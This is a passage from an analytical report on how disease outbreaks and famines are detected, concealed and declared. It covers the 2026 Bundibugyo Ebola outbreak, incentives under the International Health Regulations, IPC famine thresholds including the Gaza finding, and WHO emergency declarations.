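| 30 March | Near Bujumbura, Burundi | 35, of whom five died | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and three other viruses, then for more than 200 pathogens |
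| 22 April | Eastern Equatoria, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

Officials sent a team or opened an investigation in all four cases, but nobody published a cause for any of them. According to the study's abstract, initial tests were negative in all four, though the results for the Beni case never became public.

Bhadelia and colleagues conclude that all four clusters deserve a retrospective investigation and that nobody seems to be responsible for patients who test negative for the usual suspected diseases. They do not claim that any of these people had Bundibugyo, and they note that Kasaï is far from the outbreak and that health authorities may know more than they have published. The Burundi cluster is probably the least likely to have been Bundibugyo, because it had the widest testing and did not spread beyond the first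 group, but its genetic sequencing results were still pending when the paper was written.

They also point out that clusters in the region often go undiagnosed, and that the Ituri outbreak differed only because its case count kept growing. This weakens the idea that the four clusters were a warning officials ignored. The researchers looked at the two months before a known disaster and do not count how many similar clusters appear in a year when no epidemic follows. If there are dozens, a public alarm for each would nearly always be false, but finishing the diagnosis is cheap enough to do every time.

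### Were signals missing, or did nobody act on them?

Most disease surveillance counts known diseases. Clinics report how many cases of cholera or measles they have seen each week, and officials respond when the number is unusually high. Event-based surveillance searches news stories, social media and messages from doctors for anything unusual. Specialists at ProMED, an online service that started in 1994, check such reports and comment on them before posting them. WHO's EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) gathers online articles for analysts to sort through. These systems can pick up a disease for which nobody has a test, but they show only that people are ill, and someone still has to go there and take blood samples to identify the cause.

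Kapila argues that there were signals in 2026 and that experienced staff should have recognised them. Malaria and typhoid are common in Ituri, but they seldom kill the people nursing the patients. The deaths of several health workers within a few days point strongly to a haemorrhagic fever, as they did in Congo in 1976 and 1995. Kapila asks why the alert of 5 May caused so little alarm at WHO, and cites an analysis suggesting that a shortage of signals was not the problem.

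WHO places the failure earlier, in the clinics. Internal documents seen by Reuters describe a "critical four-week detection gap" and attribute it to health workers who did not suspect Ebola. Others blame funding cuts. *The cost of blind spots* (2026) argues that the closure of USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak detection around the world, and an International Rescue Committee official told Reuters that cuts had damaged disease surveillance in eastern Congo.

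These accounts are partly about different months. Nobody has tied any signal from February or March to this outbreak, and doctors who thought they were treating malaria had nothing to report. For that period, the lack of a sensor is the better explanation. By early May, health workers had died, several people a day were dying in one town, people were posting about the deaths on social media, and nobody had explained a set of negative samples. Experts later used social media posts to reconstruct how the virus had spread, but the relevant posts are easier to find once one knows which town to search for, so this doesn't show that anyone could have spotted the outbreak from them in April.

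The funding cuts may well have lengthened the silent period, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kapila found that the effects of conflict, aid cuts and poor management could not be separated using public data. Ebola also spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014, when USAID was still funding health programmes.

WHO has also been criticised for saying nothing in public between 5 and 15 May. Its officials say they were waiting for laboratory confirmation, according to Think Global Health. Waiting was reasonable before naming a disease, but many precautions don't depend on the name. Gloves, separate wards and safe burials protect people against any haemorrhagic fever and cost little if the alarm proves false. These precautions were badly needed, as early inspections scored infection control at 34 per cent in Mongbwalu's main hospital and 7 per cent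 in one health centre, Akem and Oben report.

WHO sent a response team after the alert, and the government declared the outbreak within a day of the first positive result, but follow-up failed where nobody was clearly responsible for it. BEACON publishes requests for information, but no one has to answer them. Muyembe described sending negative samples to Kinshasa as a reflex, which means it depends on who is working that day. A written rule would be more reliable, such as one requiring a laboratory to forward samples within, say, 48 hours whenever health workers die in a cluster and the first tests find no cause. The rule could also name the person who must close the case.

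### When the alerts themselves stop

A system that detects outbreaks is of little use to other countries if its findings aren't shared with them. The Canadian government and WHO set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in the late 1990s to scan news reports in several languages. It picked up early reports of what became the SARS epidemic in late 2002, and for years it sent alerts to WHO and foreign governments. The alerts stopped in May 2019, after managers gave more senior officials the power to approve them, and did not resume until August 2020. Meanwhile, the analysts kept scanning the news and sending a daily report within the Canadian government.

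An independent panel appointed by the health minister reported in 2021 that GPHIN's analysts had noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 and included them in the next day's report. The panel found no evidence that they could have noticed the outbreak sooner. ProMED also posted a notice about the Wuhan cases on the night of 30 December, so the missing alert probably made little difference to other governments in the case of COVID-19. GPHIN did detect the outbreak, contrary to the common claim that Canada's early warning system missed the pandemic.

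The lapse could matter more in an outbreak that nobody else has noticed. People who rely on alerts cannot easily tell a quiet month from a broken system, and the public did not learn that GPHIN's alerts had stopped until a newspaper reported it over a year later. If a system sent a short message at fixed intervals, even with nothing to report, recipients could notice when it failed.

### Missing data that look like good news

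The most common blind spot in food crises is a place that nobody can survey. The Global Report on Food Crises, which UN agencies and their partners publish every year, gives the total number of people facing severe hunger in the countries it covers. The 2026 edition had no usable data for 18 countries and territories, which is partly why its total was lower than the year before.

Suppose that 50 countries had 300 million hungry people last year. This year surveyors cannot work in five of them, which had 40 million, and the number in the other 45 rises from 260 million to 270 million. The reported total falls by 10 per cent, even though hunger rose in the countries surveyed, taken together.

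The countries missing from a hunger total are likely to include some of the worst affected. War causes hunger and also keeps surveyors away, some governments refuse to share what they know, and donors may stop paying for surveys. Readers comparing two years can partly correct for this by counting only the countries that appear in both. Publishers can help by listing the missing countries beside the total, with the last known figure for each and its date.

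The Ebola figures had the same problem in May. Confirmed cases grew more slowly between the 23rd and the 27th, but on the 27th the laboratory in Ituri analysed only three of the 73 samples it received that day. Akem and Oben warn against treating the slowdown as a fall in transmission. The Aru health zone had a confirmed case but listed no contacts, probably because nobody had traced them. Akem and Oben record a zero only where an official report explicitly gives one, and treat every blank as unknown. Similarly, the IPC's maps shade areas with too little evidence differently from areas with minimal hunger.

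## Why governments hide outbreaks, and the rules meant to stop them

Health workers in Ituri had no test for the virus that was killing their patients. In other outbreaks, officials have known enough to raise the alarm but kept quiet, because a country that reports an outbreak can lose flights, visitors and export orders within days. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to people in other countries, who gain time to prepare.

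Suppose a government knows of an outbreak that nobody abroad has noticed. If it reports the outbreak, it loses *R* in trade and tourism and receives outside help worth *H*. If it says nothing, there is a chance *d* that the news gets out anyway. The country then loses *R* plus a further *P*, because the outbreak has grown and other governments no longer trust its officials. A government that considers only its own losses does better by hiding the outbreak when

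*d* < (*R* − *H*) ÷ (*R* + *P*).

With invented figures of $2 billion for *R*, $0.2 billion for *H* and $1 billion for *P*, a government loses less by hiding an outbreak unless the chance of discovery, *d*, is above 60 per cent. The calculation leaves out illness and deaths in other countries. Halving *R* or raising *H* to $0.8 billion would lower the break-even chance to 40 per cent. Better surveillance raises *d* itself.

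### Plague in Surat and Omicron in South Africa

On 20 September 1994 a hospital in Surat, in western India, admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two of them died within a day. Bacteria in the patients' sputum looked like plague. Laboratory confirmation would take a week, and officials declared an outbreak without waiting for it. Cash and Narasimhan (2000) report in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* that as many as 500,000 people fled the area. India notified WHO, examined departing travellers and fumigated cargo. WHO asked other countries not to restrict travel or trade, but countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean stopped flights anyway. Italy put an embargo on all Indian goods, and Bangladesh and three Gulf states stopped buying Indian food.

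Official reports listed 876 plague cases and 52 deaths in India. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no cases in India's major cities, and a later Indian report said that no case met WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Peru and Viet Nam each had more confirmed cases than India in 1993 and 1994, yet no country restricted trade or travel with them.

Cash and Narasimhan report that most estimates put India's losses above $2 billion, though that figure is uncertain. They also report that India lost at least 2.2 million tourists, which is hard to believe because its official count of foreign visitors for all of 1994 was about 1.9 million. Even if the true losses were half as large, other health ministries could see that India had declared the outbreak early, followed the rules and lost heavily as a result.

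South Africa had a similar experience, though its diagnosis was much better. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and reported it on 24 November 2021. Britain was the first country to ban flights, and at least 30 countries had restricted travel within days, according to OFM's *Travel ban*. By 29 November, tourists had cancelled at least 1 billion rand ($61.9 million) of bookings, Harrisberg (2021) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Travel News' *Inbound tourism's loss is over R1bn* describes a survey in which just over 600 hotels and tourism firms expected to lose 78 per cent of their business from December to March if the bans stayed.

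These figures come from trade bodies campaigning against the bans, and South African holidaymakers later filled some of the empty rooms. But ending the bans did not undo the damage. One hotel group lost 4.5 million rand of British bookings within three hours of Britain's announcement, and its managing director told Travel News that the end of the British ban on 15 December made no difference to bookings. According to the review article *Omicron*, Omicron was already the dominant strain in Britain by then.

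A ban can still make sense for the country that imposes it. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (2025) used viral genomes and simulations to study Canada's COVID-19 restrictions and found that they could benefit public health. It also warns that such restrictions may make other countries reluctant to share discoveries. Under the cost-loss rule, a government deciding whether to stop flights weighs its own costs against its own losses, but much of the cost of a ban falls on the country that gave the warning. Bans that make sense for each government can therefore encourage the next country to delay reporting an outbreak.

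### Evidence that the cost delays reports

A government may report an outbreak late because it is hiding it or because it has not yet found it. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, tried to separate these explanations using data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. According to the summary in Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024), *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, countries that stood to lose more from trade and travel barriers reported later, as did those with stronger domestic political opposition, even after controlling for the ability to detect an outbreak. Differences in detection ability therefore did not fully explain the delays.

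This pattern holds across countries, but no statistical control for "capacity" is perfect, and a country that depends on tourism may differ from its neighbours in ways the data don't capture. The dataset also can't include outbreaks that governments hid successfully, so it may understate the problem.

Meningitis offers a closer test, because the incentive to report it changed twice. Pilgrims to Mecca faced new vaccination requirements from 1988, and from 1996 an international scheme supplied vaccine. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses a regression to compare each country with itself over time. After 1988 fewer countries reported meningitis, and the fall was sharpest among those with relatively few previous cases. After 1996 reporting rose among countries that had not reported outbreaks before. Better surveillance could partly explain the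 rise, but poor surveillance can't easily explain the earlier fall. Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that incentives probably matter more in the long run than help with surveillance.

Few officials admit to hiding outbreaks. Each government has an office, called a national focal point, that sends its reports to WHO. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5 per cent of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance, but many focal points needed approval from other officials before they could report. Any delay may therefore come from those officials, who did not answer the survey. In interviews for *Descriptive review and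 evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, focal point staff said they worried that early contact with WHO would cause needless alarm, press attention and travel restrictions.

Lower-level staff describe both problems. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, and 20 said that fear of economic damage did. The respondents were volunteers, so the results can't be generalized to the region, but they suggest that money for laboratories would solve only part of the problem.

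### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

China's health ministry first reported SARS to WHO on 11 February 2003, with 300 cases and five deaths. It later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. Investigators worked out that date afterwards, so officials were not hiding a known epidemic the whole time. Later in February, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers. SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

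The concealment in Beijing was plainer. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to journalists that the city's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. China had broken no treaty rule by reporting late, because SARS was not on the old list of diseases that countries had to report. Hiding the outbreak did not save the country's tourist trade either. Chinese hotels lost 80 per cent of their guests during the epidemic, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

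The revised treaty was in force on 30 December 2019, when Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to a local market had SARS. Police summoned him on 3 January and made him sign a letter accusing him of making false statements. He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. Li had named the wrong disease, because the virus was a new relative of the one that causes SARS, but he was right to advise colleagues to protect themselves. In March a national investigation found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

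Phelan and Gostin report that WHO learned of the outbreak from unofficial sources and had no formal report from China. Wuhan's health commission had posted a notice about 27 pneumonia cases on its website on 31 December. WHO asked the government for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January, although the treaty requires a first reply within 24 hours. Local officials said they had no clear evidence that the disease spread between people, and the government did not confirm that it did until 20 January. The Associated Press later reported, based on recordings of internal WHO meetings, that government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it.

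The Chinese government denies hiding anything. Its white paper of June 2020 says it kept WHO and other countries regularly informed from 3 January and submitted the genome on 12 January. Those dates are right, but they leave out the week before the submission, when laboratories already had the sequence. The white paper's account of openness is also hard to reconcile with the letter Li had to sign.

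The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members asked for in 2020, took a middle position. It concluded in January 2021 that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. Its final report puts more blame on slow international procedures and on governments elsewhere, many of which did little during February even though WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January. Those governments might not have acted on an earlier warning either, but three more weeks would have helped far more inside China, where the virus was still concentrated in one city.

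Fear of trade losses explains little of what happened to Li. The Wuhan police were protecting public order as their superiors understood it, and a foreign travel ban would not have hurt them personally. The model above treats a government as one decision-maker, but a rule that changes ministers' incentives may not change those of local police. PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats* says that Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia also played down the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

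### What the treaty rules changed

Reform of the International Health Regulations began in 1995 but moved slowly until SARS. WHO already followed some of the practices that the reform made law. WHO and private groups were exchanging outbreak rumours through informal networks before 2002, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

| | Before SARS | 2005 treaty | 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
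| What governments must report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever, within 24 hours | Any event that may be an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it | Same duty; governments must now assess clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause |
| Unofficial reports | WHO collected them informally | WHO can use them and ask the government to verify them | WHO must offer to work with the government as soon as it receives such a report |
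| If a government refuses to cooperate | No rule | WHO "may" tell other governments | WHO "should" tell them |
| Travel and trade limits | General limits, with details for the three diseases | Restrictions need scientific grounds, and governments must explain major ones to WHO | WHO's advice must consider the movement of health workers and supplies |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None | None | None; a "non-punitive" committee gives guidance |

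The wider duty to report seems to have helped, though its effect is hard to isolate. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of alerts on ProMED, the online service that posts unofficial reports, with the dates of WHO's own reports. The gap narrowed, and the study credits the new regulations. But the gap dropped sharply in 2003, two years before governments adopted them, and the study warns that this could distort the result. The gap was also smaller in countries with more civil liberties. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found a similar pattern, and both results fit the idea that officials report sooner when they expect the news to get out.

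WHO's power to use unofficial sources has probably done the most to stop governments hiding outbreaks. It raises *d*, the chance of discovery, without depending on a government's cooperation. In Wuhan it let WHO start asking questions within a day of the first public notice, but staff could not see the hospital records, and the treaty restricted what WHO could publish before it declared an emergency. The 2024 amendments kept those restrictions, though the Independent Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish what it knew about an outbreak without a government's approval.

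The limits on travel measures have worked worst. Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017) found that close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. She argues that declaring an international emergency can provoke barriers, because the declaration draws attention to the danger and governments face almost no penalty for ignoring WHO's advice. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to COVID-19, when border restrictions became common although WHO advised against them. On this view, the information WHO spreads under the treaty to help governments respond in proportion leads some of them to close their borders.

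No one penalizes governments for reporting late or for banning flights without good reason. Penalties for late reporting would raise *P*, but they could also give a government that had already missed the deadline a stronger reason to keep hiding the outbreak, and WHO depends on that government to let its investigators in. Penalties for needless bans would avoid that problem and lower *R*, but the countries that close their borders first are often rich and have little reason to accept such penalties. Cash and Narasimhan proposed compensating countries for the economic damage an outbreak causes. The amendments do set up a financing mechanism, but it is meant to help governments meet their duties under the treaty and would not have compensated South Africa's hotels for their losses.

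### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Besides the changes in the table, they add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require WHO to help countries get vaccines, tests and medicines once it has declared an emergency. Better access raises *H*, the value of outside help, but a country that reports an outbreak can't know whether WHO will declare an emergency. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, judge the new mechanisms to be mainly "soft, consultative, or voluntary" and weaker than an earlier draft. Governments still preferred recommendations to obligations, even after seeing in Wuhan the harm that late reporting could do.

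Amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not opt out by a deadline, in this case 19 July 2025. The United States rejected them the day before, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). A few other countries, including Italy, also opted out (South Centre, 2025).

The United States has also left WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect after the required year's notice. Phelan and Gostin explain that leaving WHO is legally separate from leaving the regulations, so the withdrawal did not by itself settle whether the US must still report outbreaks. But the withdrawal does remove American money and staff from the body that would have to check rumours of outbreaks in other countries.

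The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is a separate treaty meant to give countries more reason to report outbreaks. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get fairer access to the vaccines and treatments that companies make from them. Governments can't sign the agreement until they settle an annex on this exchange. They had hoped to finish it by the May 2026 World Health Assembly, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the goal. The agreement will then take effect only once 60 countries ratify it.

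In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases could take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush. Even a finished annex would reward a country only for its samples and data, and a government in South Africa's position would still have to expect cancelled flights.

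## How evidence is turned into a declared emergency

After a government reports a crisis, or analysts find one without its help, someone has to decide whether it deserves the highest alarm. The IPC uses numerical thresholds for how many households have no food, how many children are malnourished and how many people die each day. WHO's director-general applies three legal criteria that contain no numbers. The IPC's thresholds make a famine finding harder to manipulate, but no one can make that finding until people are already starving and surveyors have reached them. WHO can declare an emergency within days on much thinner evidence, if its director-general is willing.

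### The famine thresholds

According to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), an area is in famine when it passes three thresholds.

| Evidence | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food |
| Child malnutrition | At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished |
| Deaths | At least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease |

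In a district of 100,000 people, the threshold for deaths amounts to 20 a day, or about 600 a month.

A single household can also be in phase 5, or "catastrophe", if it has almost nothing to eat. The IPC classifies a whole area as in famine only if at least one in five people are in that position and malnutrition and deaths have also reached their thresholds. An area can therefore have many thousands of people in catastrophe without being classified as in famine.

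War often prevents surveyors from measuring all three thresholds. International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025) explains that clear evidence on two can be enough. Analysts then judge from other evidence whether the area has probably passed the third. If they decide it has, the IPC calls this famine with "reasonable evidence". If there is too little data for that but famine is probably under way, analysts can use the label "famine likely".

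L.H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and co-authors argue in *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (Lancet, 2026) that the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day can delay recognition of mass starvation, because its designers had rural Africa in mind, not cities in middle-income countries. People in a city with working hospitals normally die at a lower rate, so conditions there probably have to worsen further before deaths reach the threshold. Setting the threshold relative to each country's normal death rate would correct for this, but phase 5 would then no longer stand for the same death rate everywhere.

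### Who checks a famine finding

The working group in each country meets two to four times a year. Its members compare household surveys with food prices, fighting and weather, and debate in private until they agree on a phase for each area and how many people are in each phase. The surveys are rarely enough to decide the phase, because they use several measures of hunger, such as how varied people's diets are and whether families have begun to skip meals, and these often indicate different phases for the same place.

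A case goes to the Famine Review Committee if the working group or one of the IPC's global partners concludes that an area is in famine, or if the group cannot agree. Four to six independent experts examine the evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths, usually over two or three weeks. The working group can adjust its analysis in response, and the IPC publishes the committee's report.

In November 2020, the working group in South Sudan could not agree on how many people were in phase 5 in six counties. On 17 November, its members asked the IPC's global office for a quality check, which found some indicators above the famine thresholds in Pibor county (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2020). The famine review began two days later.

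The committee reviews every famine finding, but it reviews a phase 4 finding only if someone in the process objects. It therefore protects better against false alarms than against missed famines.

### Do analysts exaggerate hunger?

Few crises come near famine, so the threshold that matters most often is between phase 2 (stressed) and phase 3 (crisis). An area is classified as phase 3 or above when at least 20 per cent of its people are in those phases, which signals to donors that it needs help urgently. Donors and aid agencies use IPC figures to direct about $6 billion of aid a year.

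*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, Nature Food, December 2025) drew on interviews with 21 people who knew the IPC well. Many of them thought its figures were too high. One donor said that working groups had an incentive to inflate the number of people in crisis to attract money, and a former working group member thought the process probably overestimated the numbers. Nobody complained that the IPC was too cautious. The IPC had asked the researchers for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*.

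To test the suspicion, they used bunching, a method economists developed to study taxes. If the tax rate jumps at a certain income, unusually many people may report earning just less than that. Working groups usually round the share of people in crisis to the nearest 5 per cent, so a group that wanted to attract aid would record too many areas at 20 per cent, and one that feared exaggerating would record too many at 15.

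Michelson and colleagues collected 9,394 area assessments made between 2017 and 2023 in 33 countries, covering 917 million people. They fitted a smooth curve to the results, leaving out the bands around the threshold one at a time, and used it to estimate how many areas should have fallen in each band. The 15 per cent band had 46 per cent more areas than the curve predicted, while the 25 per cent band had 15 per cent fewer and the 30 per cent band 19 per cent fewer. The difference at 20 per cent was not statistically significant. The excess below the threshold roughly matched the shortage above it. Working groups seem to have rounded doubtful cases down, the opposite of what donors suspected.

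The areas at 15 per cent had about 380,000 people on average. Recording such an area at 15 instead of 20 per cent removes 19,000 people from the count and takes away the area's crisis label.

Bunching analysis relies on the assumption that the true figures form a smooth curve, cannot identify which areas the analysts marked down, and misses errors far from the threshold. The researchers also overstate one result in their manuscript when they write that 46 per cent of places in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3 or above. The 46 per cent is the excess over the curve's prediction in a single band. If the curve predicts 100 areas there and analysts record 146, the excess is just under a third of the areas in that band. Phase 2 also includes areas with even fewer people in crisis, so the excess is a smaller share of phase 2 as a whole.

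The researchers based their overall estimate on 1,849 assessments for which they had the working groups' survey data. The groups counted 226.9 million people in phase 3 or worse, some of them more than once because some areas were assessed repeatedly. A simple average of the survey measures gives 293.1 million, which would mean the groups missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Taking the worst measure in each place gives 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit. They attribute only about 6.5 per cent of the 66.2 million to shifting around the threshold, so most of the gap comes from low estimates elsewhere.

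The main question is whether the average is a fair comparison. Nobody can observe the true number of hungry people, and the IPC trains its analysts not to average the measures, because any of them can mislead locally. Eating wild plants, for example, is ordinary in some regions and a sign of desperation in others. The gap remained when the researchers dropped any one measure, so a single bad indicator is unlikely to explain it. But analysts may have good reason to discount different measures in different countries, and part of the gap would then reflect sound judgement. The study is stronger evidence that working groups tend to undercount hungry people than it is for any particular total.

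The gap was wider where the measures disagreed, and the researchers found no undercount in phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that committees worry about being accused of exaggerating, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". Her explanation is a plausible guess, since the researchers could not observe the committees' meetings. Analysts might also lower their figures because they expect food aid, but the researchers found only a weak link between the two in Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check.

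In Roulston and Smith's model, a forecaster can gain by warning less often if people then trust the warnings more. If analysts do undercount hungry people to protect their credibility, it hasn't worked. The working groups seem to have left out tens of millions, and donors still believe that they exaggerate.

### The famine finding in Gaza

On 22 August 2025, the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It was the fifth famine classification since 2004 and the first in the Middle East, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*. The IPC classified 514,000 people in the Gaza Strip, nearly a quarter of the population, as being in catastrophe. It projected that this would rise to 641,000 by the end of September and that famine would spread to two more governorates. The IPC rated the strength of its finding as "reasonable evidence", according to its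 summary, which the Food Security Cluster (2025) published.

Israel rejected the assessment the same day. COGAT, the Israeli defence body that controls the entry of aid, said the IPC had relied on "partial data" and ignored information COGAT had supplied, L'Orient Today reported. Five days later Israel asked the IPC to retract it, according to Reuters (2025). The IPC published a reply to its critics on 30 August, and COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) answered with a full rebuttal on 11 September.

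One dispute is about how to measure malnutrition. Surveyors normally compare a child's weight with its height, and the 30 per cent threshold refers to that measure. When they cannot, they measure the child's upper arm with a tape, and the IPC applies a threshold of 15 per cent. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) accused the IPC of changing its guidelines "only for Gaza". Alex de Waal, a famine researcher, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that measuring arms is standard practice when fuller data are missing. The IPC replied by citing earlier cases in South Sudan and Sudan, and Israel objected that these ignored regional differences, according to Israel National News.

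The precedents show that the IPC did not invent a lower threshold for Gaza. Israel's point about regions is harder to dismiss, because the relationship between the two measures varies between populations. A malnutrition rate of 15 per cent measured by arm circumference may therefore correspond to more or less than 30 per cent measured by weight-for-height. Only a survey that used both measures in Gaza could settle this.

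Deaths are the weakest part of the evidence. According to FDD, Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry reported 66 deaths from malnutrition between the start of the war and June 2025, then more than 133 in July alone. COGAT said that most of the people whose cases it examined had other illnesses. Even 133 deaths in a month is about four a day for the whole Strip, while the famine threshold for an area of 500,000 people is 100 a day.

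But these counts cannot rule out famine. The ministry listed deaths it attributed to malnutrition, while the threshold also covers people who die of an infection because hunger has weakened them. Officials may also never hear about someone who dies at home. Hunger can also cause the death of someone who was already ill, since sick people are among the first to die when food runs out. The committee had to infer the death rate from incomplete records, so its finding is a strong judgement rather than a measurement.

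The committee had not always agreed with people who saw famine in Gaza. In 2024 it reviewed a FEWS NET analysis of the north and found it not "plausible" because the supporting evidence was uncertain and did not converge (World Peace Foundation, 2024). In its August 2025 review, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) left North Gaza Governorate unclassified for lack of evidence, although the working group had put 40 per cent of households there in catastrophe, twice the famine threshold for food. That decision makes it unlikely that the committee was determined to find famine.

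De Waal also told the BBC that the IPC had been asking Israel since December 2023 to allow better surveys, and that Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality". If he is right, requiring complete data would let any government prevent a famine finding by keeping surveyors out. The rule on reasonable evidence reduces that power, but it also makes findings easier to dispute.

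Israel also warned that it would urge donor countries to stop funding the IPC unless the UN withdrew the report (Freiberg, *Israel threatens to target UN hunger monitor's funding over 'fabricated' famine report*, 2025). Threats like this give analysts elsewhere another reason to favor the less severe classification when their data conflict. *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) returns to the claims about the committee's August analysis.

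### One alarm for every epidemic

WHO has no equivalent of the 20 per cent line for famine. Under the treaty, an international emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a joint response. The director-general decides whether an event qualifies after weighing information from the affected countries, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on that decision and on what countries should do.

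| | IPC famine finding | WHO emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Three numerical thresholds | Three legal criteria without numbers |
| Who decides | The working group, after a compulsory review | The director-general |
| Role of outside experts | The Famine Review Committee checks the evidence | The Emergency Committee advises |
| Time to decide | Two to three weeks for the review | No fixed time; two days in May 2026, almost five months in 2014 |
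| Levels | Five phases | Emergency and, since 2025, pandemic emergency |

For most of the system's history, the director-general could only declare an emergency or not declare one. In 2014 WHO waited until 8 August to declare one over Ebola in West Africa, almost five months after laboratories had identified the virus in Guinea. By then there had been about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected governments, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. Critics had also accused WHO of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic. An independent panel that reviewed the Ebola response recommended an intermediate level of alarm, so that WHO could call for help earlier without declaring a full emergency.

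Polio shows the opposite difficulty, an alarm that WHO finds hard to end. The director-general declared the spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked the committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*. At its previous meeting, in May, the members agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue. WHO announced this three-month extension on 25 August, about three months after the meeting, according to the Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

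After twelve years, few people would call the polio situation "extraordinary" in the everyday sense. But WHO's temporary recommendations, which include vaccinating travellers from infected countries, depend largely on the emergency, and ending it would weaken them while WHO is still trying to eradicate wild polio by 2027. Much of the practical information is now in the polio status that the committee gives each affected country. Health agencies base their vaccination advice to travellers on this status, and a country that no longer counts as infected stays under observation for another 12 months. The September review changed the status of about 20 countries and territories, while the emergency remained in place.

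The 2024 treaty amendments added a "pandemic emergency", which is an international emergency over an infectious disease that has spread widely in several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and seriously disrupted their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also need a faster and broader international response. The ordinary international emergency is now WHO's second-highest alarm, as Health Policy Watch points out. The new level does little to address the delay of 2014, since the panel had wanted a level below the emergency, not above it. It may still help indirectly, because a director-general can now declare an emergency and make clear that it is not a pandemic one.

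### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, declared an emergency on 17 May 2026, two days after Congo announced the Bundibugyo outbreak. He was the first director-general to do so before convening the Emergency Committee. Normally he would have waited for its advice, as dpa's *WHO emergency committee meets to discuss Congo Ebola outbreak* explains. The treaty allows him to declare an emergency first if the affected country agrees, and to ask the committee afterwards what to recommend. Tedros had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and cited the need for urgent action, according to his 20 May briefing (WHO, 2026).

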